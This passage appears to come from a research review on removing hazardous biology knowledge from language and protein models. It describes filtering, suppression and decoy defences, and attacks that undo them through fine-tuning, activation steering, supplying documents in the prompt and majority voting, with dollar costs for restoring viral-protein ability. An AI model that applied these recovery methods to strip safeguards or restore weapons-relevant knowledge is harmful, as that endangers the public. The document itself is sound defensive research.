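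Attacks without fine-tuning gave mixed results. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 practice questions with their answers in the prompt, the filtered models did better on the test than the circuit-broken ones, so they were less well protected. The filtered models were better protected on average against an optimised text prompt.

In another attack, the team searched for changes to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the test questions. The attack worked well against the filtered models only on multiple-choice questions, so it probably improved their test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology. A variant of circuit breaking resisted the attack better than filtering did on those questions.

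Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the example questions and the activation attack, and may also have helped slightly against fine-tuning. The combination makes sense because filtering keeps the facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the whole subject, including any shortcuts it uses to guess the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version changed names and numbers in ways a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the specialist content with jumbled high-school cell biology. They mixed these texts into the final phase of training.

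The false texts slightly slowed the models' learning during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests they gave no benefit, and they often raised the biology scores. They may have made the models familiar enough with biology's vocabulary to guess better, even though false statements can't teach correct facts. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the false claims probably didn't form a consistent set of beliefs. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had implanted false beliefs successfully, so the failure surprised the team.

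Filtering also works less well against behaviour that requires no specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. They suggest that a filter can keep out a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it, whereas a model can learn how to be rude or obliging from almost any text.

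### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model trained without a fact can still use it when the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget set. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but when given it they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model.

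Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed these questions even when given an abstract that contained the answer. The team then fine-tuned each model before giving it the abstract, and every defence failed, because fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking, which was the only thing stopping the model from using the abstract. The abstract then supplied the fact that filtering had kept out of the training data. Someone who holds the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it the abstract, so adding circuit breaking to filtering does not protect against such an attacker for long.

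O'Brien and colleagues argue that such an attack gives limited help, because anyone who can find the right document for the model could also read it. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when the model can read hundreds of papers, compare their methods and plan work from them, which many people couldn't do unaided even with the papers in hand. Leaving the documents' contents out of a model's weights therefore gives less protection as models get better at using documents.

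A company that keeps its weights private could use the same property by training a filtered model and attaching a library of sensitive biology papers only for trusted users.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text and misses short hazardous passages in documents about other things. A model can learn from short passages, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology.

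The training loss normally adds up the model's prediction errors over every token. Token filtering multiplies each error by a number m, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other:

L = −Σ m_t · log P(x_t | all earlier tokens)

Here x_t is the token at position t. The model is never trained to predict the medical tokens, but it can still use them as context for predicting later tokens. A stricter version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model can't use it as context.

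The classifier has to use the surrounding text, because "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford obtained labelled examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many components, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 components related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which could process the full training text with a small fraction of the compute needed to train the model.

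The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering harmed biology prediction less than document filtering did. The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on non-biological subjects hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

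The main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that with removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about 1/7,000 as much training computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, since by the usual scaling rules the smallest model in the study would have used around 1/900 as much computation as the largest.

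An attacker needs far less than 7,000 times the compute, because he can fine-tune the filtered model on medical papers instead of repeating the original training. The model has already learned English and general science, and the papers are all on the subject it lacks. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens of such papers that 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, and removal required 13 times as many as RMU. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training.

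The model trained with removal learned to refuse medical questions despite its ignorance of the subject. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it refused few ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. For a published model, this difference matters mainly to honest users, because attackers can train the refusals away.

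### Suppression throughout training

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi tried to make it harder with DETER, which uses some of the discarded text as a negative example. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Ordinary training then resumed and could repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

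The next table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
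| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models got larger. The last row isn't quite comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and stronger token filtering at that size. They also trained each model only once, so the growth could partly be luck. Applying RMU to the finished model gave little extra protection at any size.

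The drawbacks for the developer were moderate. Suppression added one training step for every 50, and the largest model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model. Performance on biology fell more, with a loss on biology questions 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for document filtering alone. Starting suppression later in training made a 521-million-parameter model somewhat harder to attack but did more damage to its performance on biology.

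The training program also had to keep separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary and suppression steps. Optimisers use these averages to decide how to change the weights. When the two kinds of step shared them, the model looked much worse at medicine before the attack, but most of this extra damage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. An evaluator who didn't run the attack would therefore have picked the wrong version. Sharing also did far more harm to biology.

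For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used the fine-tuning settings that reached the target fastest, but they ran only fine-tuning attacks. They also leave open whether suppression reduces what the model knows or changes how the model organises it. If it changes the organisation, an attack on the activations might work better than fine-tuning. Every model also reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model had trained on.

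A filtered model caught up here after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models were still behind after 305 million, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers, which depends largely on the papers' style. A model can pick up that style from 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but it can hardly learn medicine from so little. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. The twentyfold advantage is therefore a fair comparison between training methods, but it doesn't measure how much text an attacker would need to make the model knowledgeable.

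### Separable storage and fresh copies

Filtering requires finding the hazardous text before training, and mistakes are hard to fix afterward. Another approach lets the model learn the material but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version in 2025. Gradients from hazardous text update only a reserved part of the network, and other text trains the rest. The developer deletes the reserved part before publishing the model.

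Rathi and Radford explain that this method could in principle tolerate imperfect labels. If the labels miss a hazardous document, the model may still process it mostly through the reserved weights, because those weights already predict such text best. The developer could also keep the complete model on its own servers for trusted users and publish the reduced one, without paying for two training runs.

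Deleting weights is safer than adjusting them if the knowledge was confined to the deleted part. Rounding or averaging the published weights can't restore the deleted ones. But some of the knowledge may have leaked into the remaining weights, so the reduced model needs to be tested with the same fine-tuning attacks as a filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with Shilov and colleagues' version to future work, so their results don't show whether that version would resist fine-tuning better than suppression does.

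Distillation offers a way to train a model without the hazardous knowledge, starting from one that has it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a new model to imitate an unlearned one. An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge in its weights, but the new model learns only from its outputs. If those outputs contain no trace of the hazardous material, the new model cannot acquire it, so suppressing the knowledge in the first model comes close to removing it from the second.

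Rathi and Radford describe the result as matching a model trained only on harmless data. However, the evidence comes from small models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues' models had at most 500 million parameters and were tested against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning, one-twentieth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used on their own models. The developer must also pay to train the second model, which could cost far more than unlearning for a large language model.

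How well the method works depends on how completely the knowledge was suppressed. A model can avoid stating a fact while still giving it a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, and a new model trained on millions of such probabilities might learn the difference. Distillation also copies any hazardous abilities that the unlearning missed.

### A never-taught model can still learn

A perfectly filtered model would meet the definition of removal automatically. It is itself the never-taught model N, so the residue is

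S(a(N)) − S(a(N)) = 0

for every attack a, however high the score S(a(N)) climbs. Suppose 305 million tokens of papers brought the filtered model to 45%. The residue would still be zero, because the attacker would have supplied all the new knowledge himself.

This makes N the right standard for measuring removal, but a residue of zero doesn't measure how much the attacker had to add. A published filtered model can still process scientific English and contains a good deal of general biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train their models to that point, about 1,800 times as many as they used in the attack. An attacker who downloads the model doesn't have to do that larger part of the training.

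A developer who filters therefore needs to report both how much hazardous knowledge remains in the model, which shows whether the filter worked, and how hard it is to teach the model the missing material. DETER shows that this difficulty can change even when almost no hazardous knowledge remains, so a model can be harder to teach, and in this sense safer, than one that was never taught the material.

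A model trained on filtered data only approximates N. O'Brien and colleagues' word list missed about 2% of the relevant papers in its test, and the documents it let through may have provided other ways to learn the same facts. A more capable model could also work out some of those facts from the general science that a developer wants to keep. Either problem would leave the filtered model with more knowledge than its makers intended, and a test that uses it as N would then understate how much hazardous knowledge remains in an unlearned model.

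## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Developers also filter the training data of AI models that work directly with biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral proteins, then measured how much computation it took to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. The team, which includes UK AI Security Institute researchers, put the cost of that computation at under $80, even for its largest model.

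### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* explains that the model learns which amino acids tend to occur together, and that these patterns reflect a protein's structure, function and evolution. The model can help predict a protein's three-dimensional shape and where it can tolerate a mutation.

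The Glasgow researchers studied whether such models could help with viral proteins when very little data is available, as happens early in an outbreak. Filtering out viral proteins also makes a model worse at this.

Protein models are usually open-weight. They are much smaller than the leading language models, so laboratories can easily share them and adapt them to their own work. Some developers filter viral sequences out of the training data. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

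### Five sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, where one token is one amino acid. The full training set had 49.5 million proteins, and the team tested four filters on it. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, about 0.11% of the set. The second removed proteins from all virus families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), the third removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8% in total). The team also trained an unfiltered model of each size for comparison. At 3 billion parameters, they used only the two widest filters.

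They tested the models on three tasks. The first was to predict hidden amino acids, scored by the usual prediction loss. The second was to predict the effects of mutations. For each mutation, the evaluator hides the amino acid at that position and computes

score = log P(mutant) − log P(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.30 and the mutant 0.03, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, which suggests that the mutation harms the protein. The team compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The third task was to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

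### Larger models lose more

The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed performance on viral proteins. A higher loss and a lower correlation are worse.

| Parameters | Change in prediction loss | Change in mutation correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

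An increase of 0.173 in the loss means the model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. Only the two largest models showed a statistically significant drop in mutation correlation. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

On non-viral proteins, the prediction loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts.

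The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models widens with size because the unfiltered models improve faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much without training on viral proteins, presumably because some of what they learned from other proteins also applies to viral ones.

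Most of the damage was to one virus family, the retroviruses. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction loss and were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses best, and filtering generally did the most harm to predictions for families those models predicted well. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, so filtering might harm a stronger model more.

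The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter protects against the most dangerous viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting virus families outside the official lists of controlled pathogens, but by only 0.070 on those from the listed pathogens.

### From computation to dollars

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their training, using up to 1.31 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the number used in the original training. They counted performance as recovered when it first matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size, although the filtered models were learning about these proteins for the first time.

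They measured the cost in exaFLOPs, each of which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning 3 billion parameters on 1.31 billion tokens takes about

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 1.31 × 10⁹ ≈ 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 24 exaFLOPs

An H100, a common data-centre processor, can do at most 989 × 10¹² of these operations per second. The team assumed that training achieves 34% of this, which gives

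0.34 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour

The job therefore takes about 20 processor-hours. At $4 an hour, it costs about $79, or $3.30 per exaFLOP.

The next table gives the cost for models trained with the widest filter. The costs are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. The prediction figures are for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, where recovery was slow. The dollar figures for the smaller models come from the same conversion.

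| Parameters | Predicting amino acids, exaFLOPs | Cost | Predicting mutations, exaFLOPs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

Fine-tuning on viral proteins made the models slightly worse at other proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins. An attacker would hardly notice the increase, and could keep the original weights for other work.

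The recovered model also performed like the unfiltered one after further training. The team trained the unfiltered, filtered and recovered 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations, some of them viral, then tested them on other viral proteins. The recovered model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 below the unfiltered model's. Training the filtered model on measurements of only non-viral proteins still raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. Users with no interest in viruses could therefore accidentally weaken the filter's effect, though they would not remove it.

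These prices cover only computation. They exclude the attacker's time, failed attempts, and the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this last omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. However, they tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights, and cheaper ones may exist.

None of the three tasks measures the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk. An attacker can restore a model's performance on viral proteins for $80, but how much that would help them make a weapon is unknown.

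### A price for reversing Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues did four fine-tuning runs in 17 hours on two processors. From this, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that a single run training all the weights takes close to 10 hours on one processor, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour for that type of processor.

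The method used for the protein models gives a similar figure. Fine-tuning 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, which costs about $42 at $3.30 per exaFLOP.

The price of the computation is therefore fairly certain, but how much capability it restores is less certain. Maiwald and colleagues treat the end of the 10,000-step run as the point of recovery, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one then, so the $50 attack closed only part of the gap. Nobody has measured the price of closing the rest, though even ten times as much computation would cost only about $500.

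The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, though Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may lack both. Lack of fine-tuning skill may be becoming less of an obstacle. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. It describes data filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without stopping them.

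### Evidence from Evo 2

Two earlier studies fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kinds of viral sequence its makers had left out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used 110 viral genomes and tested the model on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which for DNA is 4 if the model guesses evenly among the four letters and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Median perplexity on the unseen genomes fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, a difference from the first fine-tuned model that was not statistically significant. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, so the model had learned much more about those genomes than about viruses in general.

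Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help an unseen virus evade antibodies. It did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 where guessing scores 0.5. A specialised tool scored 0.8.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery was faster when the test virus was closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. After less than one processor-hour of fine-tuning, the model predicted sequences from an unseen species about as well as it predicted the harmless DNA from its original training. But when they left out a whole genus, the group above species, perplexity fell by only about 20% in one virus family and not significantly in another.

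Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 processor-hours raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. This would cost about $116 at Maiwald and colleagues' rate. The fine-tuned model came close to an ESM-2 model that had trained on viral proteins, although Wei and colleagues describe the correlation as modest.

They also reached 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, by training a linear predictor on its activations with 5,600 labelled mutations. They interpret this as knowledge Evo 2 acquired despite the filter. However, Evo 2's score was only 52.8% higher than the best score they got with the same method from a Llama model trained on ordinary text, which implies that Llama scored about 0.104. A model with no training on DNA sequences therefore achieved about two-thirds of Evo 2's score, so much of the result probably came from the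 labelled examples.

Neither study could measure how much ability the filter had removed, or what share of it came back, because neither had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it includes a comparison with an unfiltered model at every size.

### Whether larger models cost enough to matter

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, the cost of restoring amino-acid prediction rose 32- to 83-fold. If that trend continued, restoring a 30-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $700 to $2,400. This is a rough extrapolation from one training run per model, but it suggests that many individuals could afford to restore even a model ten times larger.

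The trend may also be slowing. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 650-million one, and dividing the larger model's 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9. That range includes the smaller model's entire range of 4.1–4.6, so the larger model may have needed no more viral data. If the amount of data has levelled off, the cost will rise only in proportion to model size, and the 30-billion-parameter model would cost $470 to $790.

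Longer training might make the missing knowledge harder for an attacker to restore. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped at 150,000 steps, and the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, with larger models needing a smaller share of their original training to catch up. Much of the conflict may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to catch up. The share falls to 30% of what it was if the original training also used ten times as many tokens, but triples if the original training stayed the same length, even though the attacker needs the same number of tokens in both cases.

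Developers usually train larger models on more data, so Rathi and Radford's setup is closer to normal practice. Under those conditions, the attack's cost can rise in dollars but fall relative to what the developer spent.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because the narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. A model that lacked one family's proteins did not readily learn to predict them from other families, so an attacker interested in that family would need its sequences. Controlling access could work for newly collected sequences but would do little about the many that are already public.

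## Retraining from the public literature

Developers collect most of their training text from the web and from published papers. An attacker can usually find the same hazardous material there that a filter finds. He can read it himself, fine-tune a model on it, or put it in the prompt, which worked even on the filtered language models.

The objection is strongest when we assume perfect removal, meaning that the unlearned model helps an attacker no more than a model that was never taught the knowledge. If public papers and a few hundred dollars' worth of computation can bring the never-taught model up to the level of an ordinary one, the attacker ends up with the same help he would have had without the removal, for slightly more money.

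Supporters of removal can reply that many attackers lack the skill to assemble the papers, and that papers leave out much of the practical know-how. They can also reply that the model adds little where a search is enough.

### Assembling the papers

O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the attacker's main obstacle. From the cost of making the WMDP benchmark, they infer that collecting fine-tuning data might take tens of thousands of dollars and substantial help from experts. The comparison is loose, because WMDP's makers paid specialists to write and check exam questions, while an attacker mainly needs papers. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into collecting data affects what a model learns from it.

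Sorting papers by topic takes less expertise than it used to. O'Brien and colleagues' filter did it with little compute, and as a precaution the team withheld the text that the filter removed. An attacker would still have to obtain the papers and judge which ones were useful to him.

No published study seems to have tested whether an AI agent could collect the literature needed to retrain a filtered model. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices and language models working alone on biology problems. In one set of long problems, the novices received the key published paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. Across the study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models. But finding a few papers for a set problem is easier than assembling thousands,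 and the models tested were from the first half of 2025. A direct test could have an agent collect papers on a harmless subject, then compare a copy of a filtered model fine-tuned on them with a copy fine-tuned on an expert's collection.

Many would-be attackers could do none of this themselves, but they would need only one person to restore a model's biology knowledge and post it online. Russinovich (2026) observes in *Fool's Gold* that copies of essentially every popular open model appear with their refusals deleted within days of its release. Fewer people may want to post a model with restored biology knowledge, because refusals annoy many more ordinary users than missing weapons knowledge does.

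### A model that answers falsely after an attack

Russinovich, of Microsoft, proposes a defence that leaves the knowledge in the weights but tries to make it useless to an attacker. He assumes the attacker will delete the refusal direction. The model refuses hazardous requests as usual until that happens, then answers them fluently but often gets something critical wrong.

To build the training data, Russinovich first deletes the refusals of the original model and collects its real answers to hazardous requests. The attacked model then rewrites each answer to change one critical element, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, while keeping the tone and the other details. During training, the program simulates the deletion and trains the attacked version of the model on the false answers. The loss has three terms:

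L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 · L_KL

L_decoy is the attacked version's prediction loss on the false answers. The other two terms are computed on the model without the deletion. L_refuse is that model's prediction loss on the original model's refusals, and L_KL measures how far its next-word probabilities on harmless text have moved from the original's. A second stage samples new answers from the attacked version, uses GPT-4.1 to judge them, and trains the model to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

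To check that simulating the attack ties the behaviour to the deletion, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to open its replies with a harmless marker. After training under the simulated attack, the model produced the marker about 0.5% of the time before a real deletion and 99.98% of the time after it. After ordinary training, it produced the marker 78% of the time before the deletion and 0.1% of the time after it.

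He then applied the full method to eight models, and seven met his criteria. After a fresh attack on each of these seven, between 51% and 90% of answers to new hazardous requests had a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence. An expert in biological and chemical weapons checked a sample and judged the answers GPT-4.1 had passed more strictly than it did. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated gains. WMDP scores did not fall by more than noise, so the method is suppression by design.

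An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. If true values recur while false ones vary, a majority vote on each critical element finds the true ones. With 64 answers per request, voting produced a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B, where the false answers often agreed with one another. If the attacker could also check every proposed value against a reliable source, that rose to 10 of 24. On a 27-billion-parameter model from the same developer, voting alone succeeded for 15 of 24.

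The defence does nothing against prompts that get around the unaltered model's refusals. It could also harm people who download an altered copy without knowing its history, because they would get confident falsehoods. Errors can also make instructions more hazardous. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

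### Repairing it with outside answers

Russinovich designed the defence for an attacker whose only source of hazardous information is the model itself. To test the effect of a second source, he collected answers to 100 public test requests from another openly available model, which came from a different family and already had its refusals removed. He fine-tuned two attacked copies of Qwen3-14B on these unchecked answers, one that had been given the defence and one that had not. He then repeated the experiment with answers that the other model had rewritten to be false. The table shows the percentage of critical elements that each model got right on other requests.

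| Fine-tuning data | With the defence | Without the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.3 | 52.6 |
| The other model's unchecked answers | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| False versions of those answers | 14.8 | 16.1 |

Fine-tuning on the unchecked answers more than doubled the defended model's accuracy, but left it well below the undefended model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The two models were almost equally accurate after fine-tuning, so the repaired model's accuracy depended mainly on the outside answers, and the defence made no lasting difference. Fine-tuning on the false answers did not improve the defended model, and it made the undefended model about as inaccurate as the defended one.

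Russinovich also fine-tuned the model on correct answers about harmless laboratory protocols. After the longer of two training runs, the share of defended answers with a fatal flaw fell from 83% to 42%, but the share of correct elements stayed at 16%. The model had become vaguer, leaving out values it would previously have got wrong. Unlearned models in earlier experiments, by contrast, often recovered their knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text. Training a model to answer falsely may be harder to undo than ordinary unlearning, although the evidence comes from one model and light fine-tuning.

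These results support the retraining objection, because retraining worked even though the attacker hadn't verified his data. Published papers have usually been checked more than another model's answers, so they might repair the model further. But the false answers show how much damage bad data can do. An attacker who trains on confident false claims from the web could end up with a worse model than he started with, and might not notice.

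### Other open models that keep the knowledge

The attacker in the repair experiment could have skipped the repair and put his questions to the other model. Removal from one model achieves little if an equally able open model keeps the knowledge. What the attacker can get is the best score among all the models he can download:

best score = max over models i of S(a(M_i))

Suppose two open models both score 70% after an attack, and removing knowledge from one lowers its post-attack score to 30%. The attacker can use the other model and still get 70%. If the other model scored 60%, the attacker would lose only 10 points, even though the developer could truthfully report a 40-point drop.

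Releasing O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, did not keep biology knowledge from anyone, because people could download a Llama 3.1 model that did much better on WMDP-Bio than even their unfiltered model. This doesn't make the experiment less useful as research.

Knowledge removal is most useful in a model that is clearly more capable than every other open model, and it stays useful until someone releases a comparable model that still has the knowledge. Russinovich therefore recommends his defence for the first release of a new model or a new level of capability. Such a lead may not last long. He describes two open models from different developers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest closed systems.

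An attacker might also take answers from an older model that contains the biology knowledge but reasons poorly, and use them to train a newer model that reasons better but lacks the knowledge. The repair experiment is a small test of this idea, but Russinovich did not verify the other model's answers, so it's unclear whether the repaired model ended up better than the model that supplied them. He lists two related attacks as untested. One pools the answers of several attacked models, and the other uses a second open model to check the first.

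The objection that attackers can switch to another model is weaker if developers act together. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge alone may protect nobody, but if every developer skips removal because the others do, the knowledge stays available. Acting together would require all the developers of the most capable open models to remove it, and even then earlier models would still be in circulation.

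### Whether search makes the model redundant

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find a document for the model could also read it, and the same reply applies to models with a search tool. If the reply is right, it answers the objection only by removing much of the reason to worry about the model.

Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that language models often help novices do computer-based work with public information that they could not do by searching. All the novices could use the internet, and some could also use language models. On eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The study was small, with 57 novices, and many of its questions had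 fixed options.

The novices didn't get all the help the models could give. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices could therefore gain more by learning to use the models better, even if the models stayed the same.

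### Know-how that papers leave out

Experimenters also need practical skill, including tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. An attacker's model can't learn from papers what nobody has written down, but neither could the original model, so this limits the help from every model, filtered or not. The need for practical skill is a reason to favour removal only when the know-how is written down in scattered places, such as forum remarks. A developer's enormous training set might include those remarks when an attacker's selection of papers doesn't, but they are also what a filter is most likely to miss.

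In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the barrier looks higher than it is because people treat very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They add that the basic skills are well documented and that the simplest route to misuse needs only those. As evidence that beginners can learn them, they cite the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. Most of these students have teachers and equipped laboratories, however, so they are weaker evidence of what a person working alone could learn.

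*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience, working without a teacher. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus, and the researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

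The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four participants in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

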